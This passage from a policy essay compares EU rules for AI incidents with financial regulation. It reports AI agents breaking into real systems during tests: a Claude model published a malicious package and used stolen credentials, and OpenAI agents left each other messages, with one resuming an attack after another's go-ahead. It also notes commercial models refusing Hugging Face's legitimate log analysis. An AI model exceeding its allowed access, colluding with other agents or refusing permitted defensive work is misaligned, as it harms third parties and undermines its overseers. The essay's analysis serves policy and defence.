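Both developers could have met the five-day deadline, but their reports would have come too late to stop the intrusions. Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion by the time OpenAI understood its own part in it, and the earliest of Anthropic's cases was about three months old. Even two days would be too long for an attack that spreads across several groups of servers in a day. Reports can still warn other companies and help the AI Office to learn, but someone at the developer has to stop the attack. Under OpenAI's new rules for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that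 the alarm is false.

A deadline that depends on the provider's knowledge also gives little protection if the provider doesn't notice the incident. In the German wiki case, outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but a spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It is unclear whether any of the four deadlines applied, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm.

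The agents moved fast, but OpenAI had about eight weeks between the first signs and the alert that led it to act. Similarly, Silicon Valley Bank's losses built up long before its two-day run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had similar monitoring at the time but did not apply it to these tests. The risk outpaced the mitigations in place, as the Code's velocity criterion requires, but partly because OpenAI had left some of its safeguards off.

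### Chain reactions that happened and ones people feared

Anthropic described a short chain reaction that began when a Claude model, believing it was in a simulation, published a harmful software package. The package stayed online for about an hour, during which 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted. The package sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get into more of the company's systems. Each step caused the next, as when a bank's default leaves its creditor unable to pay. Anthropic has not reported any further steps.

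OpenAI's agents also influenced one another. They were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages and built on earlier agents' discoveries. One agent doubted whether it was allowed to attack a real company and stopped, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. This resembles financial contagion, except that some agents read the messages and refused to take part, which a bank facing losses cannot do.

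By contrast, the companies' incidents did not cause one another. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Similar weaknesses at several developers are better described as a common exposure to test environments that were less secure than their owners believed.

The larger cascades remain hypothetical. Altered models could have spread from Hugging Face to its users, and agents with similar skills might one day disable a power grid and the hospitals that depend on it. An assessor can consider such scenarios because the Act covers reasonably foreseeable effects. The 2026 incidents are evidence that agents can take the first steps in a cascade, but they are much weaker evidence of how far it would spread.

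### Why nobody can recall published weights

Hugging Face can replace a server or a password, but it cannot undo the copying of a file. In this case OpenAI held most of the copies, and it could also cut off access to the model that had made them because it controlled the weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer cut off access to the model.

Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the original file, publish a safer version or forbid certain uses in the licence, but it cannot update or switch off the copies. By contrast, when an update made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI could restore the old version for everybody at once.

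Suppose 50,000 people download a model and its developer then discovers that it is dangerously good at attacking hospitals. If 99.9 percent of them delete it, 50 copies remain. The people who keep their copies are likely to include those who want to misuse them, so a rate that would be excellent for a recall of faulty appliances may not prevent attacks.

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, signatories must protect a model against theft and unauthorised release only until they make its weights public or securely delete them. Once the weights are public, anyone can obtain them without theft. The commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. A company that makes a stronger model downloadable can therefore end other companies' security duties under the commitment, even if they did not agree to the release.

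The rest of the safety chapter still applies, but most of it has to take effect before the weights are published. Signatories must decide whether the risks are acceptable before they proceed. The Code's list of risk sources includes a model's release strategy and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. Developers also have to test their safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's behaviour). Irreversibility is useful here because it identifies the last point at which the developer can choose whether to release the weights.

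### Safeguards after release, and what openness is good for

The 2026 incidents suggest that much of the protection against such intrusions lies outside a model's weights. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during such an evaluation. It found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's models broke into real systems despite their usual safety training, although the company thinks the separate filters on its public products would have blocked them. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without these instructions, filters or monitoring. But neither company reported results for a model with published weights, so the findings show only which protections a downloaded model could lack.

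Before releasing a model's weights, developers can test how dangerous an attacker could make it. In August 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned version was still less capable than o3, which OpenAI offered only through its own services, and the company released gpt-oss. This seems the right kind of test for an irreversible decision, because it examines what an attacker could do with the weights. Its weakness is that attackers can keep improving their methods for years after the release.

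Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Also in August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of several small models. The models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, far more than models with other safeguards. But they could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The method also seems harder to apply to hacking, since attackers find flaws using much the same knowledge that programmers need to fix them.

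Hugging Face's response to the intrusion shows a benefit of open model weights. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. This analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and it did not send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. An EU action plan released by the Council of the European Union also includes open models among those that can already strengthen cyber defences.

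Hugging Face has a business interest in this lesson because it shares open models, though it added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders broader access to its models. This could provide much of the same benefit without publishing any weights, if defenders join before they need it, but their records would still be on another company's servers.

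OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If OpenAI is right, a developer's decision to withhold its weights mainly allows more time to repair vulnerable software. That time can be very valuable, but the arrival of comparable models would make the harm of any single release harder to measure.

### When a few people can do great harm

The Code's asymmetric impact criterion applies when a small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate harm. All of Anthropic's incidents came from six runs, or about one in every 23,500 it searched. A test of 1,000 runs would probably have found no incidents.

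AI can also reduce the money and skill an attacker needs. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said that advanced AI can, in minutes or hours, create tools for exploiting software flaws. She added that a major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while AI needs only computing power.

Reach still matters because each extra user makes it more likely that somebody will attempt an attack, though it adds almost nothing to the harm of a given attack. Suppose one person in ten million would use a certain model for a devastating attack. The chance of finding such a person among 1,000 approved users is about 1 in 10,000, while 100 million users would include about ten.

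Finance has no such criterion, although some individuals in finance have been able to do great harm. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson lost £827 million and brought down Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks. Barings had let him trade with its money, and tighter limits on his account would have stopped him. The Bank of England let Barings fail because it did not expect the damage to spread. A large bank can also cause disproportionate harm, but the Basel Committee attributes this to the bank's size and connections in its score. Someone with a downloaded model does not need an employer's money or a place in the financial network to cause such harm.

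The Digital Services Act is a closer comparison, because it requires platforms to consider deliberate manipulation, and a handful of people can run thousands of fake accounts. But those people need the platform's audience to do much harm, and the platform can close their accounts. Rules on explosives or dangerous pathogens may be a better comparison, because they limit who can obtain something that one person could use to hurt many.

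### What could replace a lender of last resort

A central bank can stop a run on a sound bank because it can create the money the bank lacks. After a cyberattack, victims need clean systems, repaired software and people who know what to do, which no institution can create at will.

The nearest public equivalent in the EU is probably the cybersecurity reserve under the Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025. Member states can ask it for help from private specialists after a serious attack. But if AI agents attacked hundreds of hospitals on the same day, the specialists could not help them all at once.

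Computing power is easier to increase. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A standing reserve of computing power, with defensive models that experts had already approved, could help many victims at once. Such a reserve would be more like emergency lending than his request was, because he asked after the damage and depended on the goodwill of the company responsible. But if all the defenders relied on one model, a flaw in it would expose them all at once.

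Such a reserve would also have the limits of emergency lending. It could get a hospital working again but could not make stolen patient records secret again, just as a central bank's loan does not restore the value of bad assets. Developers can act faster by cutting off an attacker's access to a hosted model, which is closer to a trading halt. They cannot do this once attackers have downloaded the model, so only the help for victims would remain.
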